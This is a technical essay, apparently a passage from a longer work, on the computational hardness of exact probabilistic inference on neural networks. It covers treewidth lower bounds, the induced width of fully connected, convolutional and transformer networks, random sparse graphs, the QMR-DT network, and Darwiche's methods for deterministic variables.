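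A check is defined only if P(A) is above zero, and even determining whether this holds can be hard. Dagum and Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that deciding whether a probability is non-zero is NP-hard.

Approximating the answer is also hard in general. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, state that approximating a conditional probability "in any sense" is NP-hard, even with a single observed variable. To see why, take a formula whose n variables are set by fair coin flips, and add 2n extra coins. Let B be "the formula is true" and let A be "the formula is true or all the extra coins land heads". If no setting satisfies the formula, P(B given A) is 0. If at least one does, the formula is true with probability at least 2^(−n), while the extra coins all land heads with probability only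 2^(−2n). P(B given A) is then at least 1/(1 + 2^(−n)), which is above 0.999 for n = 10, so an estimate with an error of 0.4 is enough to tell whether the formula is satisfiable.

Dagum and Luby's result applies to networks whose tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. In the deterministic reading, a neural network is the extreme case because its tables contain only 0s and 1s.

### Marx's lower bound

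The results above cover Bayesian networks as a whole, but inference is easy on many of them. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024), in *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference*, point out that variable elimination takes polynomial time if the treewidth grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. With a million on/off variables and a treewidth of 20, it takes roughly 10^12 steps, about the square of the number of variables. Small treewidth is therefore enough for fast inference, but another property of the graph might be too.

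Researchers first answered this question for constraint satisfaction puzzles. Each variable in such a puzzle has d possible values, and each constraint lists the allowed pairs of values for two of the variables. A solution satisfies every constraint. The puzzle's graph has a line between any two variables that share a constraint. An algorithm by Freuder solves such a puzzle at the same cost as variable elimination.

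Marx proved in 2007 that little improvement on this is possible for any class of graphs with unbounded treewidth. If the ETH holds, no algorithm solves every puzzle on the graphs of such a class in time

f(G) × size^(o(tw / log tw)),

where G is the graph, tw is its treewidth, "size" is the length of the puzzle's description, and o(tw / log tw) means an exponent that grows more slowly than tw / log tw. The function f can be any computable function, so even unlimited time spent studying the graph in advance would not help. An earlier bound had relied on cliques, graphs in which every two variables share a constraint. Marx warns that it is misleading to conclude from such a bound that the treewidth method is optimal, because sparser graphs might have had a faster method of their own.

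*Can You Link Up With Treewidth?* (Curticapean, Döring and colleagues, 2024) sketches a short proof for cliques. It starts from the problem of colouring n points with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour, which takes time exponential in n under the ETH. The proof splits the points into k blocks and makes one puzzle variable per block, whose values are the 3^(n/k) possible colourings of that block. With 100 points in 10 blocks, each variable has 59,049 values. The constraints allow only combinations in which linked points have different colours. An algorithm that solved all such puzzles in time d^(o(k)) would solve the colouring problem in time 2^(o(n)), which contradicts the ETH. On sparser graphs, two blocks may contain linked points but share no constraint, so the proof has to compare them through other blocks. These detours weaken the bound by a factor of log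 tw in the exponent.

Whether the logarithm is necessary is a major open question. Curticapean and colleagues avoid it for dense graphs, where they prove that the exponent must be at least proportional to the average number of neighbours per variable. Their bound also holds for counting solutions, under a counting version of the ETH, which matters here because exact checks are counting problems.

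### From puzzles to Bayesian networks

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, extended Marx's bound to Bayesian networks. They translate any puzzle into a network as follows.

1. For each puzzle variable, add a variable without parents whose values are all equally likely.
2. For each constraint, add a relation node with the constraint's two variables as parents. It is true if their values form an allowed pair and false otherwise.
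3. Combine the relation nodes through "and" nodes, ending in a node A1 that is true only if every relation node is.
4. Ask whether P(A1 true) is above zero. It is exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The example has four variables with three values each and four constraints arranged in a ring. Three of the 81 settings satisfy all the constraints, so P(A1 true) is 3/81.

For the lower bound to carry over, the network's treewidth must stay close to the puzzle's. Otherwise an algorithm could be fast relative to the network's treewidth but slow relative to the puzzle's. Adding the relation nodes can raise the treewidth only from 1 to 2, and leaves it unchanged if it is already 2 or more, because the two parents of each relation node are already connected by a line in the puzzle's graph.

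A single "and" node with all the relation nodes as parents would join them all to one another in the moral graph. For a chain of 1,000 constraints, this would raise the treewidth from 1 to at least 1,000. Kwisthout and colleagues warn that even a balanced binary tree of "and" nodes can raise the treewidth too much. Such a tree can pair constraints from distant parts of the graph, and the new links then create long cycles.

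They solve the problem by arranging the "and" nodes along a tree decomposition of the graph in which each bag has at most two bags directly below it. Each bag gets one "and" node, whose parents are the relation nodes in that bag and the "and" nodes of the bags directly below. The top "and" node is A1. To get a tree decomposition of the finished network, they add to each bag its own "and" node and those of the bags directly below. Each bag gains at most three variables, so the treewidth rises by at most three.

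If we left out the "and" nodes and instead observed every relation node as true, the conditional probability would be undefined for a puzzle with no solution, because those observations would have probability zero.

An inference algorithm that beat Marx's bound on these networks would therefore beat it on puzzles too. Kwisthout and colleagues conclude that, unless the ETH fails, no algorithm can do inference on arbitrary Bayesian networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. All the randomness in their networks comes from variables without parents, and every other variable is a function of its parents. A trained network in the deterministic reading has the same form, so determinism alone does not exempt it from the bound.

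They acknowledge that their theorem is weaker than Marx's in one respect. It applies to algorithms that must accept any Bayesian network, whereas Marx's bound holds for every class of graphs with unbounded treewidth. They leave open whether inference could be faster for particular arrangements of arrows, or when the moral graph can be drawn without crossing lines. The layered wiring of a neural network is one such arrangement, so the theorem does not settle that case.

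### Hardness with on/off variables

In the clique proof, the number of values per variable grows with the problem. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, consider this a serious limitation because variables in most models have only a few values. They study undirected models with on/off variables, where each line of the graph has a table of non-negative numbers and the probability of a setting is proportional to the product of the matching table entries. They prove that for every sequence of graphs with growing treewidth, some choice of tables makes the time for exact inference grow faster than any polynomial in the treewidth.

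Their proof uses minors, which are the graphs made from a larger graph by deleting variables or lines and merging neighbours. Inference on a minor can be done by running inference on the larger graph with suitable tables. Giving a line a table of ones has the same effect as deleting it, and a table with a 1 where two variables agree and a 0 where they differ has the same effect as merging them. Every planar graph, meaning one that can be drawn flat without crossing lines, is a minor of a large enough grid, and every graph of large enough treewidth has that grid as a minor. An algorithm that was fast on any sequence of graphs with growing treewidth would therefore be fast on all planar graphs, where inference is already NP-hard.

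The argument works only if "large enough treewidth" is at most polynomial in the size of the grid. In 2008 this was a conjecture, the grid-minor hypothesis, which Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved. The other assumption is a stronger form of P ≠ NP that also rules out efficient solutions using a different program for each input size. The proof needs this form because it assumes that the steps for turning each graph into a grid are given rather than computed.

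Chandrasekaran and colleagues also show that, if the ETH holds, the time for planar graphs must be at least exponential in the square root of the treewidth. Variable elimination is exponential in the treewidth itself, so a faster method could still exist for some planar graphs. An algorithm for all graphs has less room for improvement. In *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal* (2010), Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh proved that, under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), no algorithm can find the largest set of points with no two linked in time (2 − ε)^tw times a polynomial, for any ε > 0. Trying all settings of n variables takes about 2^n steps, and the SETH is the assumption that no algorithm for satisfiability with clauses of any length can lower the base below 2. Marx calls the SETH more controversial than the ETH. The bound carries over to exact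 inference with on/off variables, because if each chosen point has a large enough weight, the size of the largest set can be read from the total.

| Result | Problem | Graphs | Values per variable | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx's 2007 bound | Constraint puzzles | Every class of unbounded treewidth | Unlimited | ETH |
| Kwisthout and colleagues | Bayesian networks | Arbitrary networks | Unlimited | ETH |
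| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Undirected models | Every sequence of growing treewidth | 2 | Stronger form of P ≠ NP |
| Lokshtanov and colleagues | Largest unlinked set | All graphs of a given treewidth | 2 | SETH |

### Worst cases and individual networks

Each of these theorems shows that an algorithm that must work for every choice of tables is slow for some choice. None of them can show that one particular network is hard. For a fixed network and a fixed question, the answer is a single number, and a program that prints this number runs instantly. Someone still has to find the number, but we can't learn how long that takes for one network from a theorem about growing families of networks.

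Some tables make exact inference easy whatever the treewidth. Suppose we keep the wiring of the running example but turn each neuron on when an odd number of its parents are on. The moral graph still has treewidth 5, but h1 is now the sum of x1, x2 and x3, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and h2 is the sum of x2, x3 and x4. Adding them cancels x2 and x3, leaving x1 + x4, which is h3. The sum of all three hidden neurons is therefore always 0, so y is never on. We can answer such questions with the same algebra in polynomial time for networks of any size and wiring that use this rule. A single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute the odd-or-even rule, so the example is about tables in general, not trained networks.

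Another example is the planar Ising model from physics, for which Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite 1966 work by Fisher. In this model, each site of a flat lattice points up or down and interacts with its neighbours. Without an outside magnetic field, the sum over all configurations can be computed in polynomial time, even though a 1,000 by 1,000 grid has treewidth 1,000.

An ordinary neural network can also be easy to check exactly despite high treewidth. Suppose a network has 10 on/off inputs, a first hidden layer of 1,000 on/off neurons, and a neuron in the next layer that takes input from all 1,000. That neuron's factor covers 1,001 variables, so the treewidth is at least 1,000 and the factor's full table would have about 10^301 entries. But the network has only 1,024 possible inputs, so we can answer any question about it by running it on each one.

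The hard tables in the proofs encode puzzles chosen for their difficulty. Training sets weights to fit data, and none of the theorems above shows whether this produces hard tables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list hardness for restricted tables, such as those whose entries don't differ too much in size, as an open problem. Restricting the tables to what neurons can compute still leaves worst-case hardness for a single neuron with large weights, binarised networks and networks with real-valued neurons. An exact method that is fast on large trained networks would therefore have to exploit some regularity in their weights or their input distribution.

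### The cost of one algorithm

The number of operations plain variable elimination needs does not limit other algorithms, though people often confuse it with the hardness of the problem itself. We can calculate that number for any given network without an unproved hypothesis, and it is the same whatever values the tables contain. The hardness theorems do apply to all algorithms, but only for the worst tables and only if an unproved hypothesis holds.

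Peyrard and colleagues, for instance, write that efficient exact algorithms "can only be designed for graphical models with limited treewidth". This is true of variable elimination, but it is true of other algorithms only if they must accept arbitrary tables. The network with 10 inputs is a counterexample to the unrestricted claim. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) finds that random Bayesian networks stop having bounded treewidth while they are still quite sparse. This limits algorithms that rely on small treewidth, but it does not prove that inference on those networks is hard for every method.

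## How large is the induced width of a trained network?

We can work out how much computation plain variable elimination needs from a network's wiring alone. In the simplest case, a fully connected network, every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it, and the treewidth has an exact formula.

### Fully connected networks

Counting the inputs as a layer, any two consecutive layers that feed a further one form a clique in the moral graph. The neurons in the earlier layer are all linked to each other because they share children in the later layer, and those in the later layer are all linked because they share children in the layer after that. Each neuron in the later layer is also linked to all its parents, which make up the whole earlier layer. The treewidth of the whole network is therefore at least the total number of neurons in the two layers minus one.

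Eliminating the variables layer by layer shows that it is no larger than the biggest such clique requires. We start with the outputs. Each output has only the last hidden layer as neighbours, and those neurons already have lines to one another, so deleting the output adds none. Then we eliminate the inputs, the first hidden layer, and so on. At each variable's turn, its neighbours are the rest of its own layer and the whole next layer, which already form a clique. No step adds a line. For a network with at least one hidden layer, and layer widths n0, n1, ..., nL from inputs to outputs, this gives

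treewidth = max(n0 + n1, n1 + n2, ..., n(L−2) + n(L−1)) − 1.

The output layer does not appear because the outputs have no children in common.

| Layer widths | Treewidth | Entries in the largest product table | Rows in the truth table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3-1 | 6 | 128 | 16 |
| 16-16-16-1 | 31 | about 4.3 billion | 65,536 |
| 784-100-10 | 883 | about 10^266 | about 10^236 |

The first row has the same layer widths as the running example, which has treewidth 5 because each of its hidden neurons takes only two or three of the inputs. The last row is a small classifier for MNIST digits, with on/off pixels and neurons.

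Elimination does worse than the truth table in every row. The product table for the inputs also covers the whole first hidden layer, so it has 2^n1 times as many entries as the truth table has rows. Observing some neurons shrinks the product table. But any check on a neuron still needs that neuron's factor, which covers all the inputs, so some product table has at least one entry for every input that the observations allow. On a fully connected network with on/off inputs, plain elimination therefore never needs a smaller table than listing the inputs does.

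*An Introduction to Variational Methods for Graphical Models* (Jordan, Ghahramani and colleagues, 1999) makes a similar argument for sigmoid belief networks, which have the same moral graph. The lines within one hidden layer of N units are enough to make exact inference take at least 2^N operations. Jordan and colleagues concluded that exact inference is generally infeasible, since networks with dozens or hundreds of hidden units were already common.

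The formula does not include depth, so a network with a hundred layers of 16 neurons still has an induced width of 31. Arrows between the inputs, which we need when neighbouring pixels are correlated, do not increase the width either, because the inputs already form a clique.

Theorists sometimes use a different treewidth for neural networks. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) study when an algorithm can find the best weights in polynomial time. One of their methods, for networks with linear activations, works on architectures of bounded treewidth, but they measure treewidth on the wiring diagram, without lines between parents. By that measure the 784-100-10 network has treewidth 100, not 883. A small treewidth of this kind does not mean that exact checks take little computation.

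### Convolution

Image networks often use convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter moves one pixel at a time over a 28 by 28 black-and-white image, producing 26 × 26 = 676 neurons. Two pixels now have a line between them only if some patch contains both.

The moral graph contains a 28 by 28 grid, so its treewidth is at least 28. For an upper bound, we eliminate the neurons and then the pixels, column by column. Each pixel has at most 58 neighbours when we eliminate it, made up of the rest of its column, the next column and part of the one after. The treewidth is therefore between 28 and 58, compared with 784 for a fully connected layer over the same image. However, a table with 2^58 entries still takes about 2 million terabytes.

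Most convolutional layers apply several filters at each location, and each filter's output is called a channel. A filter in the next layer usually takes input from all the channels in its patch, so with c channels, each location contributes c variables that are joined to one another and to all the variables at neighbouring locations. An r by r map with c channels has treewidth at least (r + 1)c − 1. For a 26 by 26 map with 16 channels, this lower bound is 431.

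Many image classifiers also end with a fully connected layer or an average over the whole map. One neuron that takes input from all 676 locations puts them in a single clique, so the treewidth is at least 676 even with one channel. The earlier layers' local wiring can't reduce it below that for questions about the output.

Local connectivity does help with questions about early neurons. If the pixels are independent, checking two neurons in the first layer requires only the pixels in their two patches. There are at most 18 of these, so we can list every combination of their values (at most 262,144). A neuron in the third such layer depends on a 7 by 7 patch, which has 2^49 combinations, too many to list on an ordinary computer.

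### Attention and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. The network is a series of blocks, each of which computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Some blocks apply a layer of neurons to each token separately. Others use attention, which moves information between tokens.

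For one token, a block of M neurons acts on a residual stream with D coordinates. Every neuron depends on all D coordinates, and each new coordinate is the old one plus a weighted sum of all M neurons. The old coordinates and the neurons form a clique of D + M variables, as in a fully connected network, so the treewidth is at least D + M − 1. Carrying the old values forward adds one edge per coordinate, between its old and new values. Eliminating the old coordinates one at a time gives an induced width of D + M, so these edges increase the width by at most one. The graph is dense because each neuron depends on and contributes to every coordinate.

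An attention head computes three short vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Each coordinate of the output at the last token depends on that token's whole query, every key, and one coordinate of every value.

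*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI. Most have 2,048 coordinates in the residual stream and 16 coordinates per query, key and value, and process texts of up to 256 tokens. At the end of a full text, a single output coordinate of one head has 4,368 parents: 16 query coordinates, 4,096 key coordinates and 256 value coordinates. Treating each score as a separate variable reduces this to 512, one score and one value coordinate per token. The treewidth is still at least 512, and it grows with the length of the text. These variables are also real numbers, so a table with only two values for each would be a simplification.

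### Why sparse connections are not enough

If each neuron has only a few inputs, every factor is small. The treewidth can still be large, because elimination combines factors and the new lines can spread across the whole graph. In *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, Yong Gao proved that this happens when the connections are random. His two-layer network has n variables in the upper layer and m units in the lower one, and each unit picks d parents at random. As n grows, the treewidth almost certainly grows in proportion to n if m/n is above

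c = ln 2 / (d ln 3 − ln(1 + 2^d)).

If m/n is below 1/(d(d − 1)), the graph almost certainly breaks into small pieces that are trees or contain a single cycle, and the treewidth is at most about d + 1.

| Parents per unit, d | Treewidth stays small below m/n = | Treewidth proportional to n above m/n = | Connections per upper variable at the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 2.4 |
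| 3 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.7 |

About two connections per upper variable are therefore enough.

The proof uses balanced separators. If a graph has treewidth at most k, then some set of k + 1 variables separates the rest into two parts, with no line between them and at least a third of the remaining variables in each. Gao shows that a random network almost certainly has no such set unless k is proportional to n.

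A division of the upper variables into A, B and a small set S fails if any unit has parents in both A and B, because that unit connects the two parts. For a fixed division with very small S, the probability that a unit's d parents all lie in A and S, or all in B and S, is at most about (1/3)^d + (2/3)^d. For d = 3 this bound is 1/3, so the probability that all m units meet the condition is at most about (1/3)^m. There are about 2^n ways to divide the variables, so the expected number of successful divisions is at most about 2^n × (1/3)^m. This shrinks to zero as n grows if m/n stays above ln 2 / ln 3, which is about 0.63.

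The theorem gives no constant of proportionality, but we can get one by putting numbers into the same argument. If a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons with three random inputs each, and S has 80 variables, the probability that one neuron respects a given division is at most 0.391. The number of possible divisions times 0.391^1000 is less than one in a billion. So although this network has only 0.3% of the possible connections, its treewidth is almost certainly at least 80, and a table with 2^80 entries is far too large to store.

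If the inputs are in a row and each neuron takes three adjacent ones, a network with the same number of connections has a treewidth of 3, however long the row is. So treewidth depends on where the connections are as well as how many there are.

For d = 2, later work has closed the gap that Gao's theorem leaves between its two values of m/n. A unit with two parents adds one random line between them, so the problem reduces to ordinary random graphs. Lee, Lee and Oum (2010), in *Rank-width of Random Graphs*, showed that the treewidth of such a graph is proportional to n once the average number of neighbours exceeds 1, which here means m/n above 1/2. The value 1.18 in the table came from Gao's method of proof. Do, Erde and Kang (2022), in *A note on the width of sparse random graphs*, gave a shorter proof and found how fast the treewidth grows just above the threshold. If the average number of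 neighbours is 1 + ε, for small ε, the treewidth is about ε³n, up to a constant factor, so a random network very close to the threshold can still be manageable.

Limiting the number of neighbours of every variable does not guarantee a small induced width either. *On giant components and treewidth in the layers model* (2014) considers a ring of n points with extra lines that pair up the points at random, so that each point has exactly three neighbours. A random selection of about three quarters of the points is likely to have treewidth proportional to n. Other selections of about the same size have treewidth 1, but using one still leaves about n/4 points to condition on.

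These results describe the whole graph, but a particular check may need only part of it. In the sparse random example with 1,000 neurons, a check on two neurons needs at most six inputs if the inputs are independent, because the calculation can leave out all the other neurons. The large treewidth matters for checks on many neurons at once, or on an output that depends on many neurons.

### The QMR-DT diagnosis network

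The best-known practical example is QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of the Quick Medical Reference diagnostic system. It has two layers, with diseases as the parents of findings such as symptoms and test results. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013), it has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows. Each finding has about 10 parents on average, and the network contains 1.9% of the possible arrows. The ratio of findings to diseases is about 7.6, far above the value of 0.17 in Gao's table for d = 10, although the arrows in QMR-DT come from medical knowledge and are not random.

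A patient's record contains only some findings, and the others drop out, but this is not enough to make elimination feasible. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) found that the largest clique in the moral graph had a median size of 151.5 variables across a standard set of difficult diagnostic cases. A table over 151 on/off variables has about 10^45 entries. *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (2013) reports that some findings have as many as 150 possible causes, so a single finding can produce a clique of about this size. Conditioning does not help much, because the median number of diseases that must be fixed to break every cycle in the diagnostic cases was 106.5.

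QMR-DT's tables also assume that each disease present has its own independent chance of causing a finding. Heckerman's 1989 Quickscore algorithm uses this assumption to compute exact answers in time exponential in the number of positive findings, while negative findings add very little work. Jaakkola and Jordan put the practical limit at roughly 20 positive findings, but the median case had 36 and the largest 61. They estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. The assumption lowered the exponent from about 150 to 36 in a typical case, but exact computation was still too slow.

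### What training does to the graph

Ordinary training does not change the moral graph, because it adjusts the weights but almost never makes one exactly zero, and a connection with a tiny weight still counts. The graph can change only if training removes connections. The 784-100-10 network has treewidth 883 both before and after training.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then looked for circuits, small sets of nodes that are enough to perform a given task. A node is a neuron, an attention coordinate, or one coordinate that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same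 training loss. One circuit, which determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Some parts of the graph stay dense even when the weights are sparse. Before each block, these models divide each of the residual stream's 2,048 coordinates by the root mean square of all of them. Each result therefore has 2,048 parents, and the treewidth of the whole network is at least 2,048, however few weights remain. At many points, the models also keep only the largest quarter of the values, which makes each result depend on all the values at that point.

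Even without these operations, the sparsity would not guarantee a small treewidth. The training method leaves each neuron with at least four nonzero weights. If each neuron were connected to four of the 2,048 coordinates at random, a layer of about 910 neurons would be enough to exceed Yong Gao's threshold. Trained connections are not random, so this comparison shows only that the treewidth could be large.

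Plain elimination is infeasible even on the quotation-mark circuit unless the text is short. If each of the circuit's 12 nodes were a single variable, the treewidth would be at most 11, and with on/off variables a product table would have at most 4,096 entries. Gao and colleagues found that they could often, but not always, replace a circuit's nodes with two-valued ones. But the network computes the nodes separately at every token, so each node is a different variable at each token. The circuit's attention head combines one key coordinate and one value coordinate from each token, so at the end of a 256-token text its output has 512 parents.

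The number of connections, which Gao and colleagues use as their main measure of interpretability, does not determine treewidth. A graph with 435 edges can be a chain with treewidth 1 or a clique of 30 variables with treewidth 29. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have an understandable role on their own. This makes the models easier to understand but does not limit their treewidth.

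Other researchers draw the graph over learned features, which are patterns of activation spread over many neurons. In their review of this work, Gao and colleagues say that feature circuits by Marks and colleagues needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. These counts give a rough lower bound on the treewidth. For example, with 5,000 nodes and 200,000 connections, the average node has 40 parents, so at least one node has 40 or more and the treewidth is at least 40. With 10,000 nodes and the same number of connections, it would be at least 20.

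The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues show which features influenced which others on one prompt. Gao and colleagues note that connection strengths that apply across all prompts are noisy, so a clean graph has to be computed for each prompt. Computing a conditional probability requires a graph that holds across the whole input distribution, so a small graph for one prompt does not bound the computation an exact check requires.

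Training can also encourage modularity, where neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between them. This lowers the treewidth much only if the groups share few inputs. Suppose the 100 hidden neurons of the 784-100-10 network split into two groups of 50, with each output reading only one group. If both groups read the whole image, the treewidth falls only from 883 to 833. If each group reads its own half of the image, and the two halves are independent, it falls to 441. Each neuron or input that sends connections from one group to another then adds at most one to the treewidth, because we can keep its variable in every bag of the tree decomposition. Modularity could make exact checks feasible for small groups with few links between them, but not for groups of this size.

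A limited literature search found no measured treewidth for a trained network of any of these kinds. Gao and colleagues have released their weights and pruned circuits, so one could run min-fill and the lower-bound methods on them directly.

### Deleting weak connections

Because so few connections can make the treewidth large, deleting the weak ones before running elimination may reduce it. Elimination still computes an exact probability, but for a network with different connections. Jordan and colleagues class pruning algorithms of this type, which Kjærulff published in 1994, as approximations that exploit near-independence between variables. Peyrard and colleagues say methods that replace the original distribution with a simpler one give "an exact answer to an approximate problem".

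Deleting a connection with a small weight can cause a large error. Suppose a neuron is on when x1 + x2 + x3 + 0.1 × x4 is at least 2.05, and all four inputs are independent fair coin flips. If x1, x2 and x3 are all on, the neuron is on. If exactly two of them are on, the neuron is on only when x4 is also on. The probability that the neuron is on is 1/8 + 3/16 = 5/16. Without the weak connection, the neuron is on only when x1, x2 and x3 are all on, and the probability falls to 1/8. If the threshold were 1.5, deleting the same connection would change nothing, because x4 would never affect the outcome.

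Weak connections can also matter in combination. A hundred inputs with weight 0.1, each on half the time, add an average of 5 to a neuron's sum. Gao and colleagues freeze deleted nodes at their average activation, which preserves this average contribution. But if the inputs are independent, their total varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Freezing them removes that variation, which can change the neuron's state when the rest of the sum is close to the threshold.

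Removing a connection whose weight training has set to exactly zero leaves the function unchanged. An exact check on a weight-sparse model is therefore exact for that model, but not for a dense model that it approximates. If the deleted weight is nonzero, the check is certain to stay exact if the deletion doesn't change the neuron's value on any input that can occur. Proving this means ruling out every combination of the other inputs that puts the sum close enough to the threshold for the deletion to change the neuron's value, which is NP-hard for a neuron with arbitrary weights.

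## Does it help that neurons are deterministic functions of weighted sums?

The moral graph shows which variables share a table but not the table's entries, so the treewidths calculated so far ignore two facts about a neuron's table. Every entry is 0 or 1, because the inputs determine the neuron's value, and that value depends only on how a weighted sum of the inputs compares with a threshold. Both facts can greatly reduce the computation needed for exact checks, though not for a large, fully connected layer.

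### Copying the table of a deterministic variable

The obvious way to use the zeros is to store only the nonzero entries. This saves little for a single neuron, since half the entries in its table are ones. The savings become significant only when we multiply several tables together.

Darwiche (2020) showed in *An Advance on Variable Elimination with Applications to Tensor-Based Computation* how to use determinism with ordinary full tables. Let f be the factor that gives a variable X as a function of its parents. Every entry in f is 0 or 1, so multiplying by f twice has the same effect as multiplying by it once, and we can add copies of f to a product that already contains it without changing the product. For any setting of the parents, only one value of X has a non-zero entry in f, so summing a product containing f over X gives at most one non-zero term. Therefore, if we split a product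 into two groups of factors and each group contains a copy of f, we can sum X out of each group separately and multiply the results.

His example is the sum over X of f(XY)g(XZ)h(XW), where Y is the parent of X. Plain elimination multiplies all three factors, which gives a table over X, Y, Z and W. With a second copy of f, the same quantity is

[sum over X of f(XY)g(XZ)] × [sum over X of f(XY)h(XW)],

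and neither bracket needs a table over more than three variables. If every variable has ten values, the largest product table shrinks from 10,000 entries to 1,000.

This is exact. For example, if X is always the opposite of Y, then when Y is 0, the terms with X = 0 are zero, and both calculations give g(1, Z) × h(1, W). The step fails if X is random. Suppose X is a fair coin flip whatever Y is, and g and h are both 1 when X is 1 and 0 when X is 0. The correct sum is 1/2, but the product of the two separate sums is 1/4.

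Unlike the copies in Li and colleagues' infinite tree, Darwiche's copies keep the same parents and therefore always agree.

His program makes one copy of a deterministic variable's table for each of the variable's children. It then builds a tree of bags and removes the variable from the bags where the copies have made it unnecessary. This doesn't help in the running example, because each hidden neuron has only one child, y, and the inputs, which have several children, are random.

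### How much the copies save

Darwiche tested the method on models of simple images. In one model, four variables give the row and column of a rectangle's corner, its height and its width. These determine other variables, which indicate whether the rectangle covers each row and column of the image. For 20 by 20 images, the copies reduced the largest table from 2^29.6 entries to 2^18.3. In a model of seven-segment digits, like those on a pocket calculator, the largest table for 16 by 16 images fell from 2^140 entries to 2^19.3. A laptop could then evaluate the calculation in 76 milliseconds.

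He also generated random networks in which each variable has two or three values. The table below gives his averages over ten of these networks, each with 150 variables and at most six parents per variable.

| Share of variables that are deterministic | Largest table, plain elimination | Largest table, with copies |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2^64.3 | 2^54.2 |
| 50% | 2^64.9 | 2^41.9 |
| 67% | 2^64.3 | 2^28.2 |
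| 80% | 2^66.4 | 2^21.3 |

These figures compare the method with plain elimination, but we can also answer any question by going through every setting of the random variables. For a trained network with n on/off inputs, this takes 2^n forward passes.

The rectangle model looks less impressive by this standard. Its four random variables have 20^4 = 160,000 settings, and the largest remaining table has about 320,000 entries, the size of a table over all four random variables and one on/off variable. The sizes also match this way for all six image sizes that Darwiche tried. The copies removed the work added by the deterministic variables, but not the work added by the random ones. The digit model seems to have even fewer cases to list, at most 10 × 16 × 16 = 2,560 if the digit and its position are the only random quantities apart from pixel noise.

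The random networks are better evidence for the method. In the last row of the table, at least 30 of the 150 variables are random, so listing their settings would take at least 2^30 cases. The largest table the method builds has about 2^21 entries. Copying does well here because each variable has few parents and the random variables are spread through the graph.

To use Darwiche's method, we need to know only which variables are deterministic, not what their functions are. This suited his goal of learning the functions from data. In a trained network we already know the functions, so we can run forward passes from the start.

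### Causal treewidth

Darwiche (2022) introduced the causal treewidth in *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* to measure what copying can achieve. It is the smallest width of any tree of bags after this kind of copying and removal, where the width is again the size of the largest bag minus one. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022) add in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* that the size of the tree must stay polynomial in the number of variables, because every copy makes the tree larger. The causal treewidth is never above the ordinary treewidth, and Chen and Darwiche (2022) note in *On the definition and computation of causal treewidth* that it can stay bounded when the ordinary treewidth grows without limit.

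Darwiche proves this with a family of graphs. A random variable U determines X1 to Xn, and another, V, determines Y1 to Yn. Each pair Xi and Yj has a child Zij. The moral graph links every X to every Y, so the treewidth is n + 1. With copies, we can process each Zij and its two parents separately, using tables over at most three variables, so the causal treewidth is 2. For n = 30, the graph has 962 variables and the treewidth falls from 31 to 2. But only U and V are random, so if both are binary, four forward passes are enough to answer any question about the network.

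Copying does not help with a neuron that has many inputs. Its table covers the neuron and all n inputs, and some bag must contain all of them, so the causal treewidth is at least n. For the 784-100-10 network it is at least 784, compared with an ordinary treewidth of 883. Finding a good set of copies can also be difficult. Han and colleagues warn that copying usually raises the width at first, and on some networks their procedure never brings it back to its starting value.

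Older methods use the specific functions in a model, for example by compiling them into a circuit of additions and multiplications. According to Darwiche, such methods have made inference practical on models whose treewidth is in the hundreds. How much computation they can save on a neural network depends on the functions its neurons compute.

### Counting with a running total

A full table for a neuron with n inputs has 2^(n+1) entries, but a threshold neuron does not need one. Its output depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs, so we can read the inputs one at a time, in any order, and keep only the running total.

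In this example, a neuron has weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 and is on when the weighted sum is at least 5. Its four inputs are independent fair coin flips. Each row below lists how many input settings lead to each total.

| Inputs read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
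| First weight 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second weight 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
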